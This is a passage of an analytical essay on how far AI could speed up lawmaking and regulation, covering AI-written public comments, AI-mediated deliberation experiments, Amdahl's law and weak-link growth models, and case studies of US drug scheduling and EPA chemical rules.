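Measurements of how much time AI saves parliaments are hard to find. In January 2026, a working group at France's National Assembly asked two members to list the uses and needs for AI there, and in May they were still setting priorities (Bonnet and Masséglia, 2026). *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) describes how US agencies already use AI for some rulemaking tasks. However, faster drafting shortens only the time spent working on a rule.

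### Writing more comments

AI also makes it easier to write comments. Even before chatbots, the US Federal Communications Commission received almost 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal about *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Only about 6% were unique, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*. An agency can use software to group identical comments and answer them together, but this is harder when AI words each one differently.

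Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warned that more varied comments would strain US agencies' existing software and could slow rulemaking further, which might appeal to people who want delay. In July 2026 GAO reported that US tax officials risked being overwhelmed by comments, and that AI made near-duplicates harder to spot. It did not report a measured delay. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no policy on mass comments or comments written with AI. A 2023 IRS proposal drew more than 44,000 comments, according to CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*. The agency is considering using AI tools to read comments, and its lawyers are checking whether they would meet the legal requirements. A 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives would give every agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

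Officials with a tool like Consult can probably keep up with reading comments, but answering them may be harder. If a comment claims that a proposed limit on a chemical rests on a faulty study, a toxicologist may need a week to check the claim, whether a person or a machine thought of it.

AI-written comments may also affect what officials decide. Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 comments from an AI-powered platform opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, and its board then rejected the plan. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) says the comments may have swayed the board. Planning Magazine reports that local planners in the United States also struggle to tell genuine comments from generated ones. If officials can't tell whose views they are reading, they learn less about what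 people want, even if they read the comments faster.

Legislatures could face the same problem with amendments. In its 2025–26 session, France's Assemblée nationale received 34,377 amendments and adopted 2,735, about 8%. These figures do not show whether AI played any part. If AI makes amendments easier to write, it could add to an already large number without giving the chamber more time to debate them.

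### The Habermas Machine

In the main experiment on whether AI can find terms that people accept, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, typically in groups of five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

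1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and pick the statements to show the group.
3. The members ranked those statements and privately criticised the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements, and the members ranked them again.

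To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. However, the mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the stage in which members criticise the draft.

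The process also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a unanimous group scores 100 and an evenly split group scores zero. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement seemed to converge about as much as those using the machine, so the method of mediation may matter more than the AI.

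The results were similar among 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who met online for three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

The machine wrote its statements in seconds, compared with several minutes for a human mediator, but people spent most of each 15-minute round reading, writing and ranking. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that AI mediation speeds up the mediator without reducing the time participants must spend. Handling more people at once could save more time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that 1,000 residents could meet at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among those groups. This is still a proposal,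 and they warn that a statement written to please so many people may be bland and hard to check against what participants said.

The experiment also differs from bargaining over a law. Members lost no money or power by endorsing a statement and could gain nothing by holding out. They could endorse a statement because it described their disagreement fairly, whereas a law must set one limit on the solvent. AI might help negotiators find a package sooner, such as a limit combined with compensation. But no mediator can find acceptable terms when the winset is empty, meaning that no proposal has enough support to replace the status quo.

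No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, and later research has mostly addressed other questions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, randomly assigned some participants to talk through an issue with an AI system before joining a group, but it mainly measured the quality of the discussion rather than how long agreement took.

People may also avoid deliberation that uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that German respondents were less willing to take part in a discussion if AI helped to run it, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the study had 1,850 participants and did not show them any AI output. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had seen its output and often liked it, so the reluctance might fade with experience,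 but those experiments can't show how people who would refuse to take part would react.

### What delay is good for

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) calls deliberation "inherently slow". It argues that people need time to understand other views, reconsider their own and reach an accommodation, and that hurrying this would destroy much of its value. The paper supports using AI to make information easier to find and understand, but not to rush the thinking. People's views did move within an hour-long session with the Habermas Machine, which is some evidence against this argument. But a survey at the end of the hour doesn't show that the change will last, or that people would accept a law that left them worse off.

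Delay also helps people outside the negotiations. If a government plans to ban the solvent, a small factory needs time to hear about the ban and work out whether it can use something else. Opponents need time to find one another, agree on a position and perhaps hire an expert. One of them may notice that the drafters overlooked a hospital that needs the solvent to make a medicine. Other errors appear only after a law has been in force for years, and faster debate won't reveal them sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that this kind of institutional learning by trial and error will be too slow if technology accelerates.

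A fair hearing also helps to win what political scientists call *losers' consent*, the losing side's acceptance of a decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. In the experiment, 181 people saw decisions on workplace policies, such as the minimum wage, that went against their stated views. Those who had used a display that let them hear other people describe the experiences behind their opinions rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust. The participants were paid online workers and none of the decisions bound them, so the experiment measured attitudes, not whether people would obey a law they disliked.

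In that study, the AI saved time for the researchers but not for the participants. It conducted more than 90 interviews in two days, which human interviewers could hardly have done, but each participant still spent about 45 minutes talking. An AI system can interview thousands of people at once, so a government could hear from many more people without extending the consultation.

Much of the time in lawmaking serves none of these purposes. The 15 days' notice before the US vaccine meeting gave outsiders a chance to prepare. Outsiders also had notice of the Italian bills that waited 84 weeks for a committee to start discussing them, because the bills were public, but few opponents need that long to organise. When a finished draft sits unread in a ministry, outsiders get no notice at all. One way to tell useful delay from queueing is to ask who would have lost a chance to learn, object or correct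 something if the wait had been shorter.

A reform of the US system for allocating donated kidneys shows how the two can be mixed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recount that patients, doctors and advocates objected that the old formula might be unfair to some groups. After 20 years and many rounds of public feedback, a new formula that weighed ten factors won wide praise. The feedback clearly improved the formula, but probably not every year of the process did.

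AI could also shorten some useful delays. With it, a factory owner might learn within an hour that a proposed rule affects her and have a technical objection ready the next day. But a trade union may still need to call a meeting before it can speak for its members. A shorter deadline would favour groups with better tools or fewer people to consult.

### Could a machine consent on someone's behalf?

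AI would save far more time if it could deliberate in people's place. Low and colleagues built a public website, Habermolt, to try this. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank them, and the statement with the most support wins. Users can correct or withdraw what their agent said, but they don't have to know about most of the discussions it joins.

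The agents' opinions were less varied than those written after an interview on the specific topic. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, opinions written from the agents' notes averaged 0.745 and those written after an interview averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the user did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews, but it suggests that the opinions agents gave on their users' behalf partly reflected the language model's habits.

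Enríquez and colleagues would limit AI's role in formal democratic decisions because, they argue, it might produce agreement without the human deliberation that makes agreement binding. On this view, an election binds the losers because voters made the choice, and a treaty binds a country because people who answer to its citizens agreed to it. If software cast the votes, the losers could reasonably object that no person had made the decision.

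One reply is that people already delegate much of their judgement. Citizens elect representatives, who rely on staff to read bills, negotiate details and recommend how to vote. Low and colleagues note that all representation leaves a "legitimacy gap", because representatives decide for people. If a senator can follow an adviser's recommendation on a treaty she hasn't read in full, it isn't obvious why the adviser must be human.

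The reply is convincing for the work that staff do, but weaker for the vote itself. A senator who follows bad advice has to defend her vote in public, and voters can remove her. A user can switch off an AI agent that misrepresents her, but only if she notices. Enríquez and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people struggle to judge who would make a good delegate, even when the candidates are human. Another danger is that agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas the advisers of different senators will make different ones.

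Having humans cast the final vote adds little delay, because a legislature can vote on a treaty in an afternoon. The long delays come earlier, while members wait for the treaty to reach them and decide whether they can support it. AI could brief them in days instead of months, but a senator who understands the treaty may still vote against it because she thinks it would hurt her state.

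## What happens when only part of a process gets faster?

If AI helps senators understand a treaty faster, the treaty gets through the Senate sooner. How much sooner depends on the share of the total time they spent trying to understand it. Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it applies to any job whose steps follow one another.

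### Amdahl's law

Let *p* be the share of the time that speeds up, and *s* the number of times faster that share becomes. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaccelerated part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The speed-up of the whole job, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so S gets closer to 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it.

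Rules in GAO's small sample took roughly four years on average. Assuming that analysis and drafting fill 40% of that time, AI that does this work ten times faster would cut the total to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time. The process would be 1.56 times faster and last about 31 months instead of 48. Even if analysis and drafting took no time, it would be only 1.67 times faster and last about 29 months.

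The 40% is an assumption, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

| Share of time spent on analysis and drafting | Speed-up if AI does it ten times faster | Length of the four-year rulemaking | Length if it took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times | 39 months | 38 months |
| 40% | 1.56 times | 31 months | 29 months |
| 60% | 2.17 times | 22 months | 19 months |
| 80% | 3.57 times | 13 months | 10 months |

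Beyond a certain point, better AI hardly shortens the process. At 40%, going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves the agency slightly less time than dropping a 60-day comment period would.

The same formula applies to research. If AI can do 95% of the work in a software project ten times faster, the whole project goes about 6.9 times faster. If a laboratory project spends half its time waiting for cells to grow or samples to come back, and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. These shares are assumptions too, but they show that the gap between research and lawmaking depends on how much p differs between them. When AI does its part of each process ten times faster, the overall speed-up for the software project is about 4.4 times as large as for the rulemaking, while for the laboratory project it is only about 16% larger. The argument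 about new hazards mainly concerns pathogens and poisons, and much of the work on those happens in laboratories.

Developers who used every kind of AI coding tool wrote about 17 times as much code but put out only 30% more releases. By Amdahl's law, that is roughly what one would expect if AI had sped up about a quarter of the work.

### When the slow part changes

Amdahl's law assumes the slow part takes a fixed amount of time, but AI may lengthen or shorten it. If AI-written comments add four months to the time an agency needs to answer the public, the rulemaking in the example takes 35 months instead of 31. An agency could also find that its slow steps could take less time than they do now, which is what the 60% is based on.

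People disagree about how much time AI could save in drug development by improving only the design of drugs. Suppose a company spends two years designing a drug and eight years testing it. Instant design would still leave eight years of tests. In an interview discussed in Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speculated that better-designed drugs might need only about a year of trials. If he is right, AI would cut the programme from ten years to about one, mostly by shortening the trials, which it does not carry out. Teslo calls this reasoning flawed, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. ProMarket, an online economics publication, reports that trials and the failures within them account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion it costs to bring one drug to market, and that AI has so far made almost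 no difference to them. That figure measures money, though, and a step that costs little can still take a long time.

The formula also describes how long one rule takes, not how many rules an agency can make. Ten comment periods can run during the same 60 days. If drafting takes up most of the staff's time, faster drafting could let them work on several times as many rules at once, even if each rule still took 31 months. That would affect both how many hazards have no law and how long each one waits for a law. But the agency would also need enough people to answer the comments and defend the rules in court.

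### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol studied what happens to an economy when productivity rises in some activities but not in others. His best-known example is a string quartet. Four musicians take as long to play a piece by Beethoven today as they did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour and earns more for it. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. *Baumol's cost disease* is the tendency of activities with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of total cost.

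Coey (2025) explains the mechanism with an economy that makes only houses and computer code, which people want in equal amounts. Suppose there are 100 workers, and each can make one house or one unit of code. Fifty build houses and fifty write code, so the economy produces 50 of each. If programmers become ten times as productive, about nine of them can write enough code to go with the houses that the other 91 workers build. Output rises to about 91 of each, or about 1.8 times as much, which matches Amdahl's law for a tenfold speed-up of half the work. The share of workers who build houses grows from 50% to about 91%.

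In the four-year rulemaking, the steps that AI doesn't speed up similarly come to take a larger share of the time. Their share rises from 60% to 94%, because they still take about 29 months while the whole process now takes only 31.

The analogy fails in one important way, because Baumol was explaining cost, not elapsed time. In Coey's economy, programmers move into building, so the slow activity absorbs more workers and more money. The slow steps in the rulemaking still take 29 months, and their share of the total time grows only because the other steps have become shorter. Cost disease might still affect an agency through pay. If AI made toxicologists more valuable to chemical companies, the agency would have to pay its own toxicologists more or manage with fewer, and having fewer could slow its rules.

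Baumol also recognised that people can find substitutes for a slow activity. Few people now need four live musicians to hear a quartet, because they can play a recording. Coey expects large productivity gains in one sector to give people strong reasons to find such substitutes in others. A legislature can likewise keep its own slow procedure and delegate some decisions to a faster body, provided that people accept that body's decisions in place of the legislature's.

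### The weak-link model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that "cost disease" is an economist's term for bottlenecks, where whatever is essential but hard to improve holds back growth. Economists also call such a step a *weak link* because it limits the whole output, and better performance elsewhere cannot make up for it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives another example. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

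*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy as a large set of essential tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people. How much the remaining human tasks hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is zero for things that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI's output and human effort in software.

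They begin with an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *c* of total cost, and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is one and the formula has the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law, but uses a share of cost instead of a share of time. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at this elasticity and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider fully automating cognitive work worth a third of the economy. Output would rise by only about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple at 0.75.

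These calculations probably understate the gain because, unlike Jones and Tonetti's full model, they don't account for displaced workers taking up some of the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their low elasticity on studies of how easily machines and other capital can replace labour. Nearly all of these studies find values below one, and one review of them puts the average at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, we would expect businesses to spend a growing share of their money on them.

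In the full model, machines also take over some of the work of finding new ideas. Those ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks. This feedback speeds up growth, while the weak links slow it down. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues much as it has since 1950, and annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a steady 2%. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and the model's income becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them, which the model sets at 0.5% a year.

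These paths depend heavily on uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti mark their March 2026 draft as preliminary, and by May the faster path in Jones's slides reached 13% growth. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

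The paths are also a poor guide to how many new hazards to expect. In the houses-and-code economy, code becomes so cheap that it makes up a tiny share of spending, so further gains in code add almost nothing to measured growth. Computer-designed molecules could become abundant in the same way. A chemist could have a thousand times as many candidate poisons to choose from while the economy still grew at 2.5%.

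### Does the model automate the last tasks too slowly?

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, well above even Jones's faster path. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because robots able to do most human labour will arrive around then. The elasticity would then matter much less, since the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, not human labour.

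Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the numbers put into Jones's model. He says that entering his assumptions into Jones's equations should produce growth like what he expects. His evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, and he assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. That assumption is the weakest step in his case, because robots have to be built, powered and repaired, and each physical trial takes time.

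In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also questions the model's equations. In the model, a new idea raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve themselves. Its parameters come from decades before AI was as capable as it is today. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

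Better forecasts of AI progress might not answer this question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress.

If the critics are right, the asymmetry between research and lawmaking probably grows. Robots that could run a laboratory day and night would raise the share of laboratory work that speeds up. If that share rose from 50% to 95%, speeding it up tenfold would make the whole project 6.9 times as fast, instead of 1.8 times. The same robots would do little to help a committee whose members disagree. Coey's point about aiming effort at bottlenecks also applies to lawmaking, because governments can change their own procedures. But they may need their opponents' consent to do so, while a company that automates a slow step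 usually doesn't.

### Do harms arrive before benefits?

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward. A benefit depends on every link working, but breaking one link may be enough to cause harm. A hospital, for example, needs power, medicines, staff and patient records. If it is short of nurses, perfect records would improve it only slightly, but destroying the records could halt much of its work. Jones's examples of harm are people misusing AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A ban on a dangerous substance is a benefit in this sense, because it protects people only after the agency has finished every step of the rulemaking and someone enforces the ban.

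Jones's argument is about the chain being attacked, but attackers also have to complete a chain of steps. To break into a bank's computers, a hacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, get past the bank's defences and reach something valuable. Nearly all of this is software work with quick feedback, so AI can speed up almost every step. Jones's claim is therefore convincing here, even though the attack has several stages.

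This argument is less convincing for biological weapons. In his slides, Jones also imagines a bad actor using AI to design a virus deadlier than Ebola. The attacker would still have to obtain the materials, make the virus, grow enough of it and release it, and any of these steps can be the weak link. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who said that bioweapons are hard to make and work badly. She concludes that near-term AI may change this less than people think. The trial in which novices with AI did no better at the three core tasks of making a virus is consistent with her conclusion, though it was small and used models from mid-2025.

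However, an attack with many steps can become much more likely to succeed without becoming much faster. Suppose it has ten steps, and an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If AI makes success certain at five of them, the chance rises to 1 in 32, even if the other five take as long as ever. But if one of the steps that AI doesn't help with has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the whole attack can't have a better chance than that. So how much AI helps an attacker depends heavily on whether the difficulty is spread over many steps or concentrated in one, and we can't tell which from the success rate for the whole attack.

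The number of people who try also matters. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, as saying that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do usually lack the expertise or resources to make a biological weapon. If AI supplied some of the missing expertise, more of the people with a motive could make a serious attempt, and only one would have to succeed.

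Accidents fit Jones's claim better than deliberate attacks do. A laboratory that already holds a dangerous virus has completed most of the difficult steps for legitimate reasons, and a single containment failure may be enough to start an outbreak. If AI helps more laboratories make such viruses, such failures can happen in more places.

A toxic solvent is different again, because much of the harm depends on the same steps as the benefit. A company has to develop the solvent, build a plant and find customers before many people can use it or breathe it in. A bottleneck that delays its sale also delays most of the harm and gives regulators more time to test it. They may still need many more years to discover that it causes cancer, and AI can't shorten the time a tumour takes to grow.

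## Can expert agencies act faster than legislatures?

A legislature that wants to ban ten toxic solvents can pass ten statutes, or it can pass one that lets an agency ban any solvent that meets a stated test. Delegation saves time because lawmakers have to agree on the aim and the powers only once. The agency doesn't have to wait for room on a legislative committee's agenda, and its staff can work on several decisions at the same time.

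Delegation can also get around a deadlock. In the example where the House wants a limit of 6, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 1, no statute could move the limit from 2. Suppose an earlier Congress had let an agency set the limit, and the agency chose 4. The two chambers would now accept only a stricter limit and the president only a looser one, so they couldn't agree on a statute to overrule the agency. But US presidents appoint the heads of most agencies, and this president would probably pick someone who left the limit at 2.

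Agencies can still be slow. Major US rules often take more than a year, and a few take over a decade. An agency's speed depends a lot on what the legislature has asked it to decide.

### Lists, standards and approvals

The simplest power an agency can have is to add an item to a list. The legislature has already written the duties and penalties that go with the list, so the agency only has to show that the item belongs there. Setting a standard takes more decisions. To limit a solvent in workplaces, an agency must decide how much workers may breathe, which uses to ban and what cost to companies is acceptable. Each decision needs evidence and gives somebody a reason to object.

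A legislature can instead forbid a product until an agency approves it, as US law does with new medicines. This changes who bears the delay. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does nothing about a new medicine, the medicine stays off the market, whereas workers keep breathing a workplace chemical until an agency acts. An approval requirement leaves no governance lag, because it covers each product before anyone has invented it. However, it makes patients wait longer for good medicines, and it does little about people who never apply for approval, such as drug traffickers.

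The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a narrower power to screen any "significant new use" of a chemical. The EPA used it against Inhance Technologies, whose process for treating plastic containers produced PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. The agency had found PFAS in a pesticide that came in such containers, and argued that a use was new if the EPA hadn't known about it before. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA*, a federal appeals court rejected that reading in March 2024 and threw out the EPA's two orders. The EPA therefore couldn't use this power against an existing use that regulators had overlooked.

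### Fentanyl and its relatives

US drug law sorts dangerous drugs into five lists called *schedules*. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can list a drug permanently, the FDA must evaluate it on eight factors, and the DEA can't list the drug if the FDA recommends against it. The DEA then publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments, and opponents can challenge the result in court. This process can take years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025).

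Congress added a faster route in 1984. To avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", the DEA may put a drug in Schedule I for two years, and may extend this by a year if it has started the permanent procedure. It must consider only three of the eight factors: the drug's history of abuse, the extent of the abuse and the risk to public health. It must give 30 days' notice, but it needn't invite public comments, and its temporary orders are exempt from judicial review.

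Even this route was too slow for drugs related to fentanyl, a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Chemists can alter the fentanyl molecule in many ways, and each change makes a different drug. Between 2015 and early 2018, the DEA issued eight temporary orders against 17 of these drugs. It added eight of the 17 in less than two months, since its notice of late December 2017, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), had counted only nine. But the agency explained in the final order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018), that each time it listed a drug, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule again and traffickers sold the result as uncontrolled.

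With that order, the DEA listed a whole class of drugs at once. It defined a *fentanyl-related substance* as any unlisted drug whose molecule differs from fentanyl's in one or more of five ways. The definition covers thousands of chemicals, including some that nobody has yet made.

| Date | Step | Months since the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2017 | The DEA tells health officials that it plans to list the class | 0 |
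| 29 December 2017 | It publishes its 30-day notice | 2 |
| 6 February 2018 | The temporary order takes effect | 3 |
| 6 February 2020 | Congress extends the order on the day it would have expired | 27 |
| April 2021 | The DEA permanently lists ten members of the class by name | 41 |
| 16 July 2025 | Congress makes the listing of the class permanent | 92 |

The DEA issued a binding rule in three months, and Congress took almost seven and a half more years to make it permanent. There was no governance lag for drugs in the class that chemists first made after the order took effect.

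The DEA still needed Congress because its temporary power would expire, and a permanent listing required the full evaluation. Health officials doubted that they could fully evaluate thousands of substances, many of which nobody had studied. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021) covered ten drugs, a small fraction of the class. Congress could list the whole class without any evaluation, but it first extended the temporary order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025).

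Much of the dispute was about punishment. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), lawmakers heard that more than 100 civil rights groups objected to class-wide listing because it would bring more drugs under mandatory minimum sentences. Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2021) compared the policy with the crack cocaine laws of the 1980s, which sent disproportionate numbers of people of color to prison. The DEA's order only postponed this argument in Congress. The Senate passed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) in March 2025 and the House passed it in June, according to Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law*. The act uses the same five chemical changes as the DEA's order, and it applies the mandatory minimums.

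It is less clear how much the order reduced harm. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) found that law enforcement reports of fentanyl analogues not listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. But the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the class order, and the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11. If the earlier figure included them, which seems likely, then counting them in both periods gives a fall of only about 17%. GAO did not determine what caused the fall, and China, a major source of these drugs, introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019.

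By December 2020, federal prosecutors had used the class order in only eight cases. The order may have deterred people from making new variants, or traffickers may have preferred ordinary fentanyl. The number of people sentenced for trafficking fentanyl itself rose from 895 in fiscal year 2019 to 3,639 in 2024. Even without the order, prosecutors had been able since 1986 to charge people who sold unlisted analogues, but they had to prove to each jury that the drug was similar enough to a listed one.

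Listing a class could still matter a good deal if AI speeds up chemistry, because the law would already cover every new drug that fits the definition, and the agency's work would not grow with the number of drugs. But regulators can define a class only around features they know to be dangerous, so a new kind of poison would probably fall outside every existing class. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes critics' point that the fentanyl definition may include inactive substances and miss dangerous opioids with a different structure.

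### Asbestos and methylene chloride

The EPA has had the power to restrict toxic chemicals since 1976, and in 1989 it used the Toxic Substances Control Act to order a phase-out of most uses of asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer and other lung diseases. Two years later, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the rule. At the time, the act required the "least burdensome" restriction that would control the risk, and the judges held that the EPA had not shown that its phase-out met this test. To do so, the agency had to examine milder rules and explain why each would fail. Many uses of asbestos stayed legal for decades, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025).

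Congress removed the test in 2016 and told the EPA to decide whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before considering the cost of restricting it. The EPA finished its evaluation of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use in the United States, in December 2020. It banned the remaining uses in March 2024, giving companies time to adapt. The second ban came 35 years after the first and almost eight years after the reform.

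Industry groups then sued because they thought the ban went too far, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it didn't go far enough. In June 2025, under a new president, the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule. It said this would take at least 30 months, given its other work (Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*, 2025). Three weeks later it dropped the idea (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025) and said it might issue guidance for companies instead.

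On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges to the EPA's asbestos rule because no group had proved that the rule concretely harmed it or its members. The judges did not decide whether the rule was lawful, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, and the ban remains in force.

The EPA had lost a similar case two months earlier. Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers, and breathing enough of it can kill. After a ten-year process, the EPA banned 40 uses and restricted the other 13. For those 13, it limited the average concentration over an eight-hour shift to 2 parts per million, while the existing workplace standard allowed 25. On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the rule. According to the National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, which is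 sympathetic to industry, the judges held that the EPA had to assess the risk of each use separately instead of judging the chemical as a whole. They also held that it had wrongly ignored workers' protective equipment and had too little evidence for its limits.

The EPA had already told the court that it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). After the ruling, the health group Toxic-Free Future said people had known for decades that the solvent could cause cancer and kill, as Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports. The older standard still covers workers. The EPA is now considering how the decision affects its rules on trichloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride.

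### Why delegation was slower for chemicals

Congress let the DEA act temporarily on the basis of three factors, without court review. It required the EPA to support a permanent rule with "substantial evidence", and the Fifth Circuit now requires a separate finding of risk for each use of a chemical. Methylene chloride had 53 uses. When the DEA sought to make its temporary listing of a whole class of drugs permanent, it too faced a standard of proof that it couldn't meet.

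The agencies also faced different opponents. The drugs in the DEA's class had no accepted medical use and therefore no lawful industry to defend them, while chemical companies have lawyers and business to lose. In *Ossification's demise*, Johnson found that opponents challenged 75% of the economically significant rules that the EPA finished between 2001 and 2005. According to the ossification thesis, this kind of pressure slows rulemaking.

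Changes of government delayed the EPA further. It adopted the whole-chemical approach in 2021, under President Biden, and revised its finding on methylene chloride to match. Under President Trump it has proposed to abandon that approach for all chemicals and to leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). Two cases can't show how much each of these causes matters in general. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* sorts the likely causes of delay into technical difficulty, procedure and politics, and finds no hard evidence on their relative importance.

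### Do faster rules fail in court?

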